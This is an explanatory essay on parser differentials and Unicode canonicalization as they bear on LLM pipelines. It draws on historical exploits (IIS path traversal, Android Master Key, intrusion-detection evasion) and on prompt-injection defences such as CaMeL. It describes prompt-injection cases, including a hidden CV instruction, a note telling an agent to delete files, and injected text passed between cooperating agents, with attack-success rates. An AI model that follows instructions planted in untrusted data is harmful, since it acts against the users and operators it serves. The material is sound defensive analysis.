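# Lessons from Unicode canonicalization and parser differential attacks for LLM pipelines

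## Why components read the same string differently

A parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same input differently. Both accept the input without reporting an error, and each uses its own interpretation. Most of these differences are harmless, but some let an attacker present one thing to the component that checks the input and another to the component that acts on it. Three well-studied families of attack work this way: path traversal, in which a file path leads out of the folder a server is meant to expose; HTTP request smuggling, in which two servers divide web requests at different points; and lookalike names, in which an attacker spells a name with letters that resemble the real ones.

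Systems built around a large language model (LLM), a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it, pass text through a chain of ten or more components. Different people wrote these components for different purposes, and most of the components interpret the text afresh, so they can disagree about it. The older failures in Unicode handling and parsing are therefore relevant to LLM systems, but whether the older remedies still work is a separate question.

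### Bytes, code points and characters

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the standard that nearly all current software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+"; the letter a is U+0061. The Unicode Consortium maintains the standard, which has 1,114,112 code points available. An encoding turns code points into bytes. On the internet that is usually UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes for each character (Yergeau, 2003, *UTF-8*). Unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation (the old ASCII set) take one byte each, while accented Latin letters such as é take two.

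The file name café.txt looks like eight characters, but Unicode can represent the é in two ways. It can be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain e followed by U+0301, a combining accent that attaches to the letter before it.

| Spelling of é | Code points in the name | Bytes in UTF-8 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code point, U+00E9 | 8 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 2E 74 78 74 | 9 bytes |
| e, then U+0301 | 9 | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 2E 74 78 74 | 10 bytes |

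The two names look the same on a screen. Both are correct Unicode, and the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* page tells programmers to compare them as equal, most easily by first converting both to the same spelling. A program that compares only their bytes will treat them as different. Apple's old HFS+ file system stored file names with the accents split off. Its successor, APFS, does not enforce that, but the Finder on a Mac still splits them. So a name can leave one machine with 9 bytes and come back from another with 10, even if nobody meant to change it.

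Some byte sequences are not valid UTF-8, and decoders do not handle them uniformly, according to the secure-coding wiki of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). A decoder may substitute a replacement character, delete the invalid bytes, interpret them under another encoding, or stop and report an error. Two components can therefore get different text from the same bytes before either parses it.

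### Escapes and parsing

An escape represents one character with a sequence of others, usually because a format reserves the character or cannot include it directly. In a web address, é becomes `%C3%A9`, its two bytes in hexadecimal. It can also appear as `&#xE9;` in HTML and `\u00E9` in JSON. A component that decodes the escape reads é, while one that doesn't reads a short run of ordinary ASCII characters.

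Whether a string counts as normalized can depend on whether its escapes have been decoded. For example, the letter a followed by the HTML escape for a combining accent is already normalized under Unicode's rules, the Unicode Consortium explains, because the string contains only ASCII. It is not normalized under the World Wide Web Consortium's rules, which treat the escape as the accent it stands for.

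Parsing turns a string into a structure. For example, it splits a path into folders and a file name, a web address into a host and parameters, and a JSON text into names and values. Formats often don't specify how to handle every case, so each parser has to choose. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, discuss a web address that sets the parameter foo twice, first to 1 and then to 123. Go's HTTP package returns 1, while Django, a Python web framework, returns 123. Both projects document their behavior, and neither result is a bug.

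JSON has the same gap. Under its specification, names within an object should be unique but don't have to be, so parsers handle duplicates differently. Disagreement between parsers seems to be common. *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers* (Kivalo and Ginzboorg, 2026) reports exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the parser pairs tested.

### Canonical forms and parser differentials

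Canonicalization is meant to remove disagreements between components by converting input to a canonical form, the one agreed representation among several that mean the same thing. For café.txt, a team might choose the 9-byte spelling with every escape decoded. OWASP's *Canonicalization, locale and Unicode*, a guide from a web security nonprofit, recommends converting all user input to the chosen form before making any authorization decision. This advice depends on everyone choosing the same form. Ali and Smith list differing canonical forms among the root causes of parser differentials, so canonicalization can also introduce disagreements.

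*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes a parser differential as two or more components that "fail to interpret input equivalently". They belong to the school of language-theoretic security, which applies formal language theory to input handling. Ali and Smith began with a narrower definition, in which two parsers accept the same valid input and build different structures from it, but they had to loosen it to cover their own cases.

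One reason is that the input often isn't valid. In 2022 researchers showed that Zoom's server and its chat client parsed malformed UTF-8 differently. One parser read three bytes as a single character, while the other read them as three characters. When the edge of an XML tag fell among those bytes, the receiving client parsed two messages where the server had forwarded one. Differences in decoding bytes can therefore lead components to attribute a message to different senders. The fix was to add a missing validity check.

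Two components can also parse a string identically but interpret the result differently. At GitLab, a code-hosting platform, the front server ignored a header that made the application behind it treat the request as a different kind. A tool that compared only the two parse results would have found no difference.

### The checker and the actor

The security cases share a pattern in which a checker decides whether an input is acceptable and an actor then uses it, but the two read it differently. The actor therefore carries out a reading that the checker never approved.

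The Android "Master Key" bugs are a simple example of two parsers reading the same file differently. An Android app arrives as a ZIP archive. One program on the phone verified the developer's signature and another installed the contents, each with its own parser. The ZIP format permits two files with the same name and doesn't specify which one to use. One parser kept the first and the other kept the last, so the phone could verify one file and install another. In a related bug that didn't require duplicate names, the verifier misread a length field as a signed number and looked for the file's data in the wrong place. Momot and colleagues report that the eventual fix included using the same parser for verification and installation.

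Components that share a parser can still read the same input differently, for a reason that was clear by 1998. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied network intrusion detection systems, which search copies of passing traffic for signs of known attacks. Because such a monitor doesn't control the traffic, it has to predict how the receiving machine will interpret it.

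Networks sometimes split a packet of data into fragments, each labeled with its position, and the receiving host reassembles them. Fragments can overlap and carry different data for the same position. For example, one fragment might supply the letters c, a, t, and a later one an r for the third position. The host reads "cat" if it keeps the old data and "car" if it uses the new data. Ptacek and Newsham compared six operating systems and found that Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the old data, while 4.4BSD, Linux, HP-UX 9.01 and Irix 5.3 used the new data for some arrangements of fragments. A monitor can't determine which word the host read without information about which operating system the host runs.

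Ptacek and Newsham described two kinds of error. In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the host rejects, and the extra data hides the pattern the monitor is looking for. In evasion, the host accepts a packet that the monitor rejects. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but worsens evasion, because a passive monitor can ignore a packet but can't stop it from travelling on. All four commercial products they tested were vulnerable to these attacks.

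Some of these differences came from ordinary carelessness, such as failing to verify checksums, and vendors could fix them. Others were harder to fix because they depended on the network around the host. For example, a packet carries a limit on how many network hops it may make, so it can pass the monitor and expire before it reaches the host. Even a monitor with a perfect parser could not predict this without a map of the network, because that information is not in the packet.

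Security engineers now classify these problems as *CWE-436*, "Interpretation Conflict", in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws. The entry cites Ptacek and Newsham as its first example. It defines the weakness as a case where product A "handles inputs or steps differently than Product B", which leads A to take "incorrect actions based on its perception of B's state". MITRE classes it under improper interaction between components that each behave correctly. That description fits the evidence only in part, since the Zoom and Android cases involved plain bugs, but it explains why testing components one at a time so often misses the problem. According to MITRE, the weakness generally appears in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus software and other intermediaries that act on how they expect a client or server to behave.

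GCVE's *CWE-436*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 289 vulnerabilities to the label. One from September 2026 concerns fast-uri, a library for handling web and mail addresses. The library checked percent-encoded field names against a list of reserved names, then decoded them when it stored them.

### The stages of an LLM pipeline

Suppose an assistant answers questions about a company's documents and can also rename or delete files. A request typically passes through the following components in roughly this order, though many systems leave out a stage or run one twice.

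| Stage | What it does to text |
|---|---|
| Document loader | Extracts plain text from PDFs, web pages and emails, dropping most layout and markup |
| Retriever | Finds stored passages that relate to the request and adds them to the model's input |
| Input filter | Accepts, blocks or edits text on its way to the model |
| Chat template | Joins system, user and tool messages into one long input, with special markers between them |
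| Tokenizer | Cuts that input into numbered units called tokens, often pieces of words |
| Model | Predicts further tokens, which the tokenizer's vocabulary turns back into text |
| Output parser | Finds any tool call in the model's text and extracts the function name and arguments |
| Guard | Approves or denies the tool call; it may be a program or a person |
| Tool router | Matches the call to a tool and forwards it |
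| Executor | Runs the call, often passing the arguments to a file system, database or shell with rules of its own |
| Display | Renders the answer, the retrieved text or a request for approval on a screen |

Several pairs in this table fit the older pattern. An input filter is in much the same position as the 1998 monitor, since it examines text and has to predict how another component, the model, will interpret it. Unlike the monitor, the filter can also block the text. A guard and an executor correspond to Android's verifier and installer. The chain also loops, because the result of a tool call usually goes back through the chat template as a new message, so text written by an outsider can enter partway through.

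Unlike the other components in the chain, the model is a parser only in a loose sense. An engineer can inspect a ZIP parser's code and compare it with a specification, but a model's reading of a sentence depends on its training and the surrounding text, and no document defines the correct reading.

"Parser" is a loose word for people too, but Ali and Smith include them, which seems right for a pipeline with a human guard. They describe a 2022 malware campaign in which the attacker named an attachment with words that read like part of a sentence. When the PDF reader asked the user whether to open the file, the name blended into the program's message, making it look as though the file had passed verification. The user could therefore mistake what the software treated as a file name for an assurance that the file was safe.

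### When a disagreement becomes a vulnerability

A parser differential becomes a vulnerability when a security decision depends on how the input is read. Go and Django read a duplicate parameter differently, which is harmless when each program works alone. But if a Go service checks whether a user may open account 1 and a Django service behind it then opens account 123, the user has bypassed the check. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) warns of this arrangement, in which several services parse the same input and attackers use the discrepancy to bypass controls. The vulnerability can arise without a bug in either program if a designer overlooks a difference that both manuals mention.

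The direction of the disagreement also matters. A guard that treats too many strings as forbidden will refuse harmless requests, but it will not let a forbidden one through.

The mildest consequence of having two spellings of café.txt is a failed search. If the user types the 9-byte name and the index holds the 10-byte one, the retriever finds nothing, which makes the answer worse but doesn't compromise security. The mismatch can be more serious when a guard compares bytes to enforce a list of files that the assistant must never delete. If the list contains only the 9-byte spelling, the guard will approve a call to delete the 10-byte one. The result then depends on the executor's file system. If it keeps the two spellings distinct, the call refers to another file or to none, and the protected file survives. If it converts every name to a single spelling, as HFS+ did, the call deletes the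 protected file.

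## Listing the components and finding which can be made to agree

Preventing a mismatch like the one over café.txt starts with listing each component and what it does with text, because nobody can foresee the mismatch without that information.

### Recording how each component reads

For every component in the pipeline, an auditor writes down:

- the input it accepts
- the specification it follows, with the version, and what that specification leaves open
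- what it decodes or converts before using the text
- what it does with malformed input
- which security decision rests on its reading

The middle three entries each match an older failure: JSON's loose rule on duplicate names, fast-uri's late decoding and Zoom's malformed bytes. The last entry is for setting priorities, since eleven components make 55 pairs that could disagree, but only some of those pairs connect a component that checks input to one that acts on it.

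Manuals rarely describe how a component handles malformed input, so it is usually quicker to send the component a few broken strings and see what it returns. Some components also need several rows because, as Ali and Smith note, programs often scatter parsing and validation through the code that uses the input. Researchers call this shotgun parsing. One parser they looked at ran grep, a text-search command, to find a keyword in its input.

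For café.txt, four rows might look like this. The file system is ext4, which is common on Linux, with its default settings.

| Component | Accepts | Follows | Decodes or converts | Malformed input | Decision that rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Text from the document loader | Its own settings | May lowercase letters or strip accents | Depends on the loader | Which documents reach the model |
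| Tokenizer | Text or UTF-8 bytes | The vocabulary and rules shipped with the model | No escapes; some tokenizers normalize first | Often falls back to single bytes | Whether a string is ordinary text or a special marker |
| JSON parser | JSON text | The JSON standard | Turns `\u00E9` into é | Usually rejects broken syntax; varies on bad characters | Which file name the guard checks |
| File system | Any bytes except zero and the slash | The operating system's rules | Nothing | Stores it unchanged | Which file the call deletes |

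None of the components in these rows reliably converts the two spellings of é to one. The JSON parser decodes `\u00E9` to the single code point and `e\u0301` to the letter and accent, so the two names stay different and the file system keeps them as two files. The model sits between the tokenizer and the JSON parser. It writes the name again in its tool call and may not reproduce the spelling it received. If the model had a row in the table, its "Follows" entry would be empty.

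### Input as a formal language

Language-theoretic security, the school to which Momot and Bratus belong, defines precisely what it means for two parsers to agree. In an early statement, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues blame much of the insecurity of software on input formats that nobody could parse reliably.

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly that set. Language-theoretic security treats a program's valid input as a language. The parser must act as a recognizer, which accepts every string in the language, rejects all others, and always stops. Suppose a tool takes file names made of one to twenty letters from a to z, followed by .txt. This rule defines a language that includes menu.txt but not café.txt, whether the é is encoded as one code point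 or two, and a few lines of code can check any string against it. A program that instead searches names for characters known to cause trouble has no such definition, so nobody can say whether its list of characters is complete.

A recognizer only determines whether a string fits a grammar. A parser also builds a parse tree, which records how the grammar's rules divide the string. To find disagreements, Sassaman and colleagues give two implementations of one specification the same input and list the differences between their trees. They call this a parse tree differential attack, though it works equally well for auditing. In their notation, a sender encodes a message M with a function E and a receiver decodes it with D. Problems can arise wherever D(E(M)) differs from M.

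The main example concerns the certificates that browsers use to verify a website's identity. Certificate authorities read the site's name as a string of stated length, which could include a zero byte, but some browsers stopped reading at the first zero byte. An authority could therefore sign a certificate for a name the applicant controlled, and these browsers would accept it for a different site.

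### When a program can prove that two parsers agree

Comparing parse trees one input at a time can find disagreements but can't rule them out. Ruling them out would take a program that determines whether two grammars describe the same language. Whether this problem is decidable, meaning that some program always stops with the right answer, depends on how complex the grammars are.

| Class of language | Machine that recognizes it | Example | Are two languages equal? | Does one contain the other? |
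|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | The file names above | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Adds a stack, with one possible move at each step | Nested brackets | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free in general | Adds a stack, and may guess | Palindromes, where the machine guesses the middle | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The undecidable case follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. We can write a program's run as a string of snapshots of its memory, from start to halt, with every second snapshot written backwards. Any string that is not a correct, finished run contains at least one mistake, such as a snapshot that doesn't follow from the one before it. A machine with one stack can catch the mistake if it is allowed to guess where to look, because it can put one snapshot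 on the stack and compare the next one with it. The set of all strings that are not correct, finished runs is therefore context-free.

If the program never halts, no string is a correct, finished run, so the set contains every string. A general method for comparing context-free grammars could check whether this set equals the set of all strings, and so determine whether the program halts. Turing showed that no method can determine this for every program, so no general method for comparing context-free grammars exists.

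This argument relies on nondeterminism, so it doesn't apply to deterministic context-free languages. Whether their equality is decidable remained an open question for about thirty years, until Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that it is.

These results cover only which strings a parser accepts, not the trees it builds from them. For security, two parsers should accept the same strings and also divide them in the same way, which Ali and Smith call strong equivalence. This stricter condition is easier to check because it is decidable for all context-free grammars. The method puts a new pair of brackets around the right-hand side of every rule, so that each string shows the structure of its tree. Bracketed grammars are always deterministic, and equivalence is decidable for deterministic grammars. Ali and Smith suggest using this method to compare two grammars for the same format. It requires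 that the parsers have grammars, though, and hand-written parsers usually don't.

Undecidability rules out a general method for checking whether two parsers agree. It is still possible to prove that two particular parsers agree, but implementers of a complex format may have no reliable way to check. Sassaman and colleagues draw two principles from this. A format should need no more computing power to parse than its purpose requires, and components that exchange messages need equivalent parsers. Equivalence is more practical to verify for simpler formats, so a format shouldn't allow nesting if its messages don't need it. Sassaman and colleagues also warn about length fields, because a format in which one value determines the structure of another part is no longer context-free.

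The containment column matters more for guards. A guard can reject calls that the executor would accept, but it should approve only calls that are safe to run. Checking that the safe set contains every approved call is undecidable even for deterministic context-free languages, but decidable when the safe set is regular. This is a good reason to give tools short, flat arguments with fixed fields.

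The most direct way to get equivalent parsers is to use the same parser twice. Sassaman and colleagues describe several tools that screened database queries with a grammar other than the database's own, typically a version of the SQL standard, without proof that the two matched. Dejector, a tool from 2005, used the PostgreSQL database's own grammar instead, so it worked only with one revision of PostgreSQL's parser. A guard that uses its executor's parser would likewise have to change whenever the executor does.

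These precedents give much less reason to expect that putting a monitor in front of a weak component will protect it. As with the intrusion monitors of 1998, the designer still has the original problem and must also ensure that the monitor and the component interpret input the same way. A more elaborate monitor can make matters worse because this agreement is harder to establish.

### Eight root causes

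In their 2023 survey, Ali and Smith sort eighteen published cases under eight root causes. Some cases have more than one cause, and the counts below place each case under the heading where they list it.

| Root cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Programming bug | 3 | Given a malformed XML comment, one parser in Apple's iOS found only its start and another found a start and an end |
| Ambiguous delimiter | 3 | A zero byte ended a website's name for some programs and not for others |
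| Disagreement carried from one format into another | 1 | Zoom's UTF-8 error changed where XML messages began |
| Different canonical forms | 1 | One server kept the part of a web path after a semicolon, and the server behind it removed that part |
| Ignored meaning | 1 | GitLab's front server ignored a header that the application obeyed |
| Ambiguous meaning | 4 | A mail program verified one of two "From" lines and displayed the other |
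| Human reader | 4 | A reader could not easily tell whether someone had changed a PDF before or after its signing |
| Ambiguous specification | 1 | Three specifications bear on whether the host part of an email address may contain an underscore |

The counts don't measure how common each cause is, because Ali and Smith chose cases whose cause they could establish from public information. The range of causes is still informative. A developer can fix a programming bug inside one component, but most of the other causes arise when someone writes the specification, designs the system or shows text to a user.

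Comparing grammars would also miss several of these cases. For example, it would miss duplicate names, because no context-free grammar can require all the names in an object to differ. Ali and Smith recommend attribute grammars, which attach values and conditions to the rules, and they would compare intermediate forms, such as a normalized web address, as well as the final trees. An inventory's column on decoding and conversion therefore needs as much care as its column on specifications.

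### Whether a language model is a parser

There is a good case for treating an LLM pipeline as an ordinary system with many parsers. Most of its components are conventional software. The principle of equivalent parsers covers any system that turns data structures into bytes and back, and a chat template does this when it flattens a list of messages into one string for the model to interpret. In Sassaman and colleagues' account of injection, which also fits LLM pipelines, the attacker exploits a weak boundary between commands and data by supplying text that one component uses to build another's input.

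In theory, even the model belongs to the easiest class in the table, the regular languages. With fixed weights and no randomness, it gives one output for each input, so the prompts that lead it to call a delete tool form a definite set of strings. That set is finite because the model can read only a limited number of tokens, and every finite set of strings is a regular language.

This last step also shows where the argument fails. A model with a 100,000-token vocabulary and a context window of 100,000 tokens has about 10^500,000 possible full-length prompts, and nobody has a usable description of that set that is simpler than the model itself. So when a model deletes a file because a retrieved note contained an instruction to do so, there is still no separate grammar for judging that the model misread its input.

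*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, makes a similar objection by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, text that a user types into a form becomes part of a database command. Parameterized queries prevent this because the application sends the command and the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. In prompt injection, a developer combines instructions and untrusted text in one prompt, and the model follows an instruction in the untrusted text. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

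The database fix works because a database engine processes commands and values differently. According to David C, a model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark some text as data, or train a model to prioritize instructions, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that outsiders may always be able to mislead, and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

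Training has nevertheless achieved a lot. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models in a simulated system of cooperating agents. With no outside defense, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. They caution that the attacks were a fixed set, and that a large competition in which attackers could adapt had found successful attacks on every leading model it tested. Even on the fixed set, zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, at 95% confidence. A model can evidently learn to tell instructions from data quite well, but the evidence is a rate measured under particular conditions, and a parser with a grammar can offer more than that. The objection seems right here, though it applies only to the model's own reading, not to the rest of the pipeline.

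### Enforcing the separation outside the model

If the model can't guarantee a boundary between instructions and data, ordinary code around it might. David C recommends this approach and cites CaMeL, a system from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, released in 2025 and published at the SaTML conference in 2026. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two separate models. Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL fixes a flaw in that proposal in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

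Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the file mentioned in Bob's last note and rename it menu.txt. CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. A privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the note. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It keeps the results in variables that the privileged model doesn't see.
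3. Where the program needs someone to read the note, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, here a file name.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

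The program might look like this:

```
note = get_last_note(author="Bob")
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does this mention?", note)
rename_file(old=name, new="menu.txt")
```

An instruction in the note to delete every file has no effect, because the program has no delete call and the quarantined model can't add one. This is close to a parameterized query, with the program as the command and the note as a value. The note can still mislead the quarantined model into returning the wrong file name, which was the flaw in the two-model proposal. CaMeL addresses this with labels, which record that `name` comes from a note somebody else wrote, so a policy can refuse the call or ask the user first.

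The policy is also a checker, since it checks data before a tool uses it. If it compares `name` with a list of protected files byte by byte, the two spellings of café.txt cause the same problem as before. CaMeL keeps data from acting as instructions, but its components still have to interpret the data the same way.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel settings. Testers can add attacks to these tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran each of the sixteen banking tasks three times and compared CaMeL with and without its policies. Some attack runs didn't finish, so the last column leaves them out.

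| Model | Policies | Harmless runs completed correctly | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Most of the protection comes from fixing the program in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the program for the user's task would not contain. The policies stop the few remaining attacks, but they also cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half.

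Other runs show a similar pattern. *SecureClaw* (2026), which compares CaMeL with a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded and that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the 97 tasks without attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and CaMeL completed 49. Some of the other tasks failed because the model wrote a poor program, which a stronger model might not do. Others failed because a policy refused a call, even though the program was sound.

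Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with its policies switched off on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the loss comes from having to write the whole program before seeing any data. CaMeL can only follow branches already in its program, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

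The difficulty grows when the data is harder to predict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The agent's program had to plan for pop-ups and page layouts that might never appear, and an attacker could still make the agent take a wrong branch of its program by disguising part of the screen.

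CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task, using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. People also have to write and update the policies, and Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start to approve everything.

The guarantee also has gaps. It holds only where the labels are right, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, leaving a value with a less restrictive label than it should have. They also found that information can leak through the loop that retries failed programs, which is outside the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the design treats the user's initial prompt as trusted, though it may contain text from elsewhere. Nikolaou and colleagues note that because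 a policy applies to one call at a time, it can't naturally express a rule about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. Their extension checks such rules against the program before it runs.

The most instructive gap for a pipeline appears when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one agent may put text from an outside source into its request to another. The second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the outside text as an instruction. Each agent follows its own rules, but the two assign the same string a different status, so this is effectively a parser differential. Across the five models, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and all the remaining successful attacks had this cause. When they passed outside data through a separate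 channel and kept its labels attached, no attacks succeeded. This lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points.

Some of CaMeL's drawbacks may come from its implementation. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language. They proved, with a proof checker, that untrusted data in this language cannot influence protected actions unless the program explicitly permits it. On GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 harmless banking runs with its protections on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Tracking where data came from can't help much here, because the user wanted the agent to follow the file's instructions.

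### Sorting the inventory

Another column in the inventory can record whether each component follows a specification. The JSON parser, file system, tokenizer, chat template and tool router all do, or could if their owners wrote one. The owners can make these components agree by sharing a parser, simplifying the format, or settling in writing whatever the specification leaves open. They can then treat any remaining disagreement as a bug.

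The model belongs with the components that cannot be made to agree, as do any filter or retriever that relies on a learned model and any person who approves calls. Testers can measure how often these components read a string as intended, but even a very good rate covers only the strings tested. The designer therefore has to limit what a wrong reading can do, by restricting the available tools and by placing code with a specification between the model and anything that matters. Any row of the inventory where a security decision depends on the model's reading alone needs attention first.

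## Decoding and resolving a path before checking it

A file tool is one of the easier places to put ordinary code between a model and something that needs protection, because operating systems document how they look up files and programmers have decades of practice at confining a program to one folder. But programmers have also repeatedly made the mistake of checking a path before the software has finished working out where it leads.

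Path traversal exploits this mistake. A program tries to open a file in a known location, and an attacker causes it to open one somewhere else (Neil, 2025, *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, Go programming language blog). Suppose a tool may open only files in `/safe_dir/`. Two dots in a path mean the parent folder, so a path that starts with `/safe_dir/` can still lead outside it. A symbolic link in `/safe_dir/` can do the same, because it is a folder entry that points to another path.

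### Checking before and after resolution

*CWE-180*, MITRE's catalogue entry for validating input before canonicalizing it, gives the example of a Java program that accepts a path if it starts with `/safe_dir/`, then converts the path to canonical form and returns the result. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes this test but resolves to `/`, the root of the file system. The corrected program resolves the path first and applies the same test to the result.

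The table compares the two orders on MITRE's path and three others, assuming that no symbolic links are present.

| Requested path | Resolves to | Check, then resolve | Resolve, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safe_dir/café.txt` | `/safe_dir/café.txt` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `/safe_dir/../` | `/` | Accepts | Refuses |
| `/safe_dir/old/../café.txt` | `/safe_dir/café.txt` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `/other/../safe_dir/café.txt` | `/safe_dir/café.txt` | Refuses | Accepts |

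The early check wrongly accepts some requests and wrongly refuses others, but only the error in the second row is dangerous. Banning two consecutive dots altogether would stop that request, but it would also refuse the harmless request in the third row and do nothing about symbolic links. The ban would also fail if a later step changed the text. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-179*, the broader entry on early validation, a script checks a folder name for two consecutive dots and then deletes every tilde, which can join two dots that a tilde had separated. MITRE expects early validation errors to become more frequent as secure programming spreads, because they usually come from badly built defenses.

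### The IIS flaws of 2000 and 2001

The best-known case involved Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's web server, which was supposed to serve files only from a site's web folders. Microsoft (2000) announced in October that a certain kind of malformed web address could reach any file on the same drive as those folders. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal* (2000), IIS blocked a plain path that led out of the web folders but accepted the same path when some of its characters were encoded in an unusual way. This let visitors run programs on the server, because the account that handled anonymous requests could execute most operating system commands by default.

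Contributors to the security mailing list Bugtraq (2000) identified two faults. Rain Forest Puppy, the researcher who reported the flaw to Microsoft, wrote that IIS seemed to decode the characters after checking the path. Another contributor pointed out that the decoder should not have accepted those bytes, because they were already invalid under the UTF-8 specification of the time. Microsoft's patch addressed the second fault by treating the malformed address as invalid. The company had released the patch two months earlier for a different flaw and hadn't known that it also fixed this one.

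In November 2000, a faulty patch for another problem made IIS 5.0 servers vulnerable again, even if they had the earlier fix, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by NTCompatible.

In May 2001 Microsoft (2001) announced another way out of the web folders. When a visitor asked to run a program on the server, IIS decoded the request, checked it, and then decoded it a second time. A harmless name shows the effect. In a web address `%25` stands for a percent sign and `%20` for a space:

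| Stage | Name |
|---|---|
| As sent | `menu%2520old.txt` |
| After the first decoding, when the check runs | `menu%20old.txt` |
| After the second decoding, when the server uses it | `menu old.txt` |

The server approved one name and then used another. Microsoft blamed an implementation flaw and did not say that the earlier fix had introduced it, so this looks like a separate bug with much the same result. Rejecting malformed UTF-8 could not have prevented it, because every character in a doubly escaped name is valid. This time the fix changed the order, so that IIS ran its security checks only after every translation step.

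CERT Coordination Center's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) urged administrators to update quickly because attackers had already widely exploited a similar flaw from 2000. According to Microsoft's *Overlong UTF-8 escapes bite*, the older flaw also helped the Nimda worm spread. Nimda appeared in September 2001, about a year after the first patch for that flaw.

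### Why Unicode forbade the longer encodings

The unusual encoding in the first IIS flaw came from a gap in the rules for UTF-8. The one-byte pattern holds seven bits of a code point, and the two-byte pattern holds eleven. The letter a needs only seven, but an encoder could pad it with four zeros and store it in two bytes. This is called a non-shortest or overlong form. Any ASCII character can have one, including the characters that separate folders in a path.

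Version 3.0 of the Unicode standard forbade programs to produce non-shortest forms but allowed them to interpret such forms. The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigendum #1* (2000) illustrates the danger with an example in which process A performs security checks without looking for non-shortest forms, then passes the bytes to process B, which interprets them. The consortium adopted the correction in November 2000, a few weeks after the IIS announcement, and its files from that period include part of the Bugtraq discussion. Unicode 3.1, published in March 2001, incorporated the change.

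Davis (2004), a draft report on Unicode security, compares the process that checks input to a gatekeeper whose approval the other components trust. The gatekeeper could look for every longer byte sequence that encodes the same character, but then every gatekeeper would have to do this correctly. Unicode 3.1 instead made the decoder responsible for rejecting these sequences, at least for the first 65,536 code points, which include all of ASCII. If each character has only one valid byte sequence, a checker that compares bytes and a component that decodes them will always identify the same characters.

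In October 2000, the Unicode Consortium received a proposal that included an exception for fast programs that skip error checking when their data is guaranteed to be well formed. An auditor who finds such a program in a pipeline should ask which component provides that guarantee.

The rule also does not solve the café.txt problem, because both spellings of é are already in their shortest form, and it does not cover compatibility normalization, which can replace one character with another after a check.

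### A procedure for opening a file

These failures suggest a procedure for any tool that confines requests to one folder:

1. Decode the path a known number of times, and don't decode it again.
2. Refuse the request if the encoding is malformed.
3. Resolve the path through the operating system, including symbolic links.
4. Check that the result is inside the permitted folder.
5. Open the same object that was checked.

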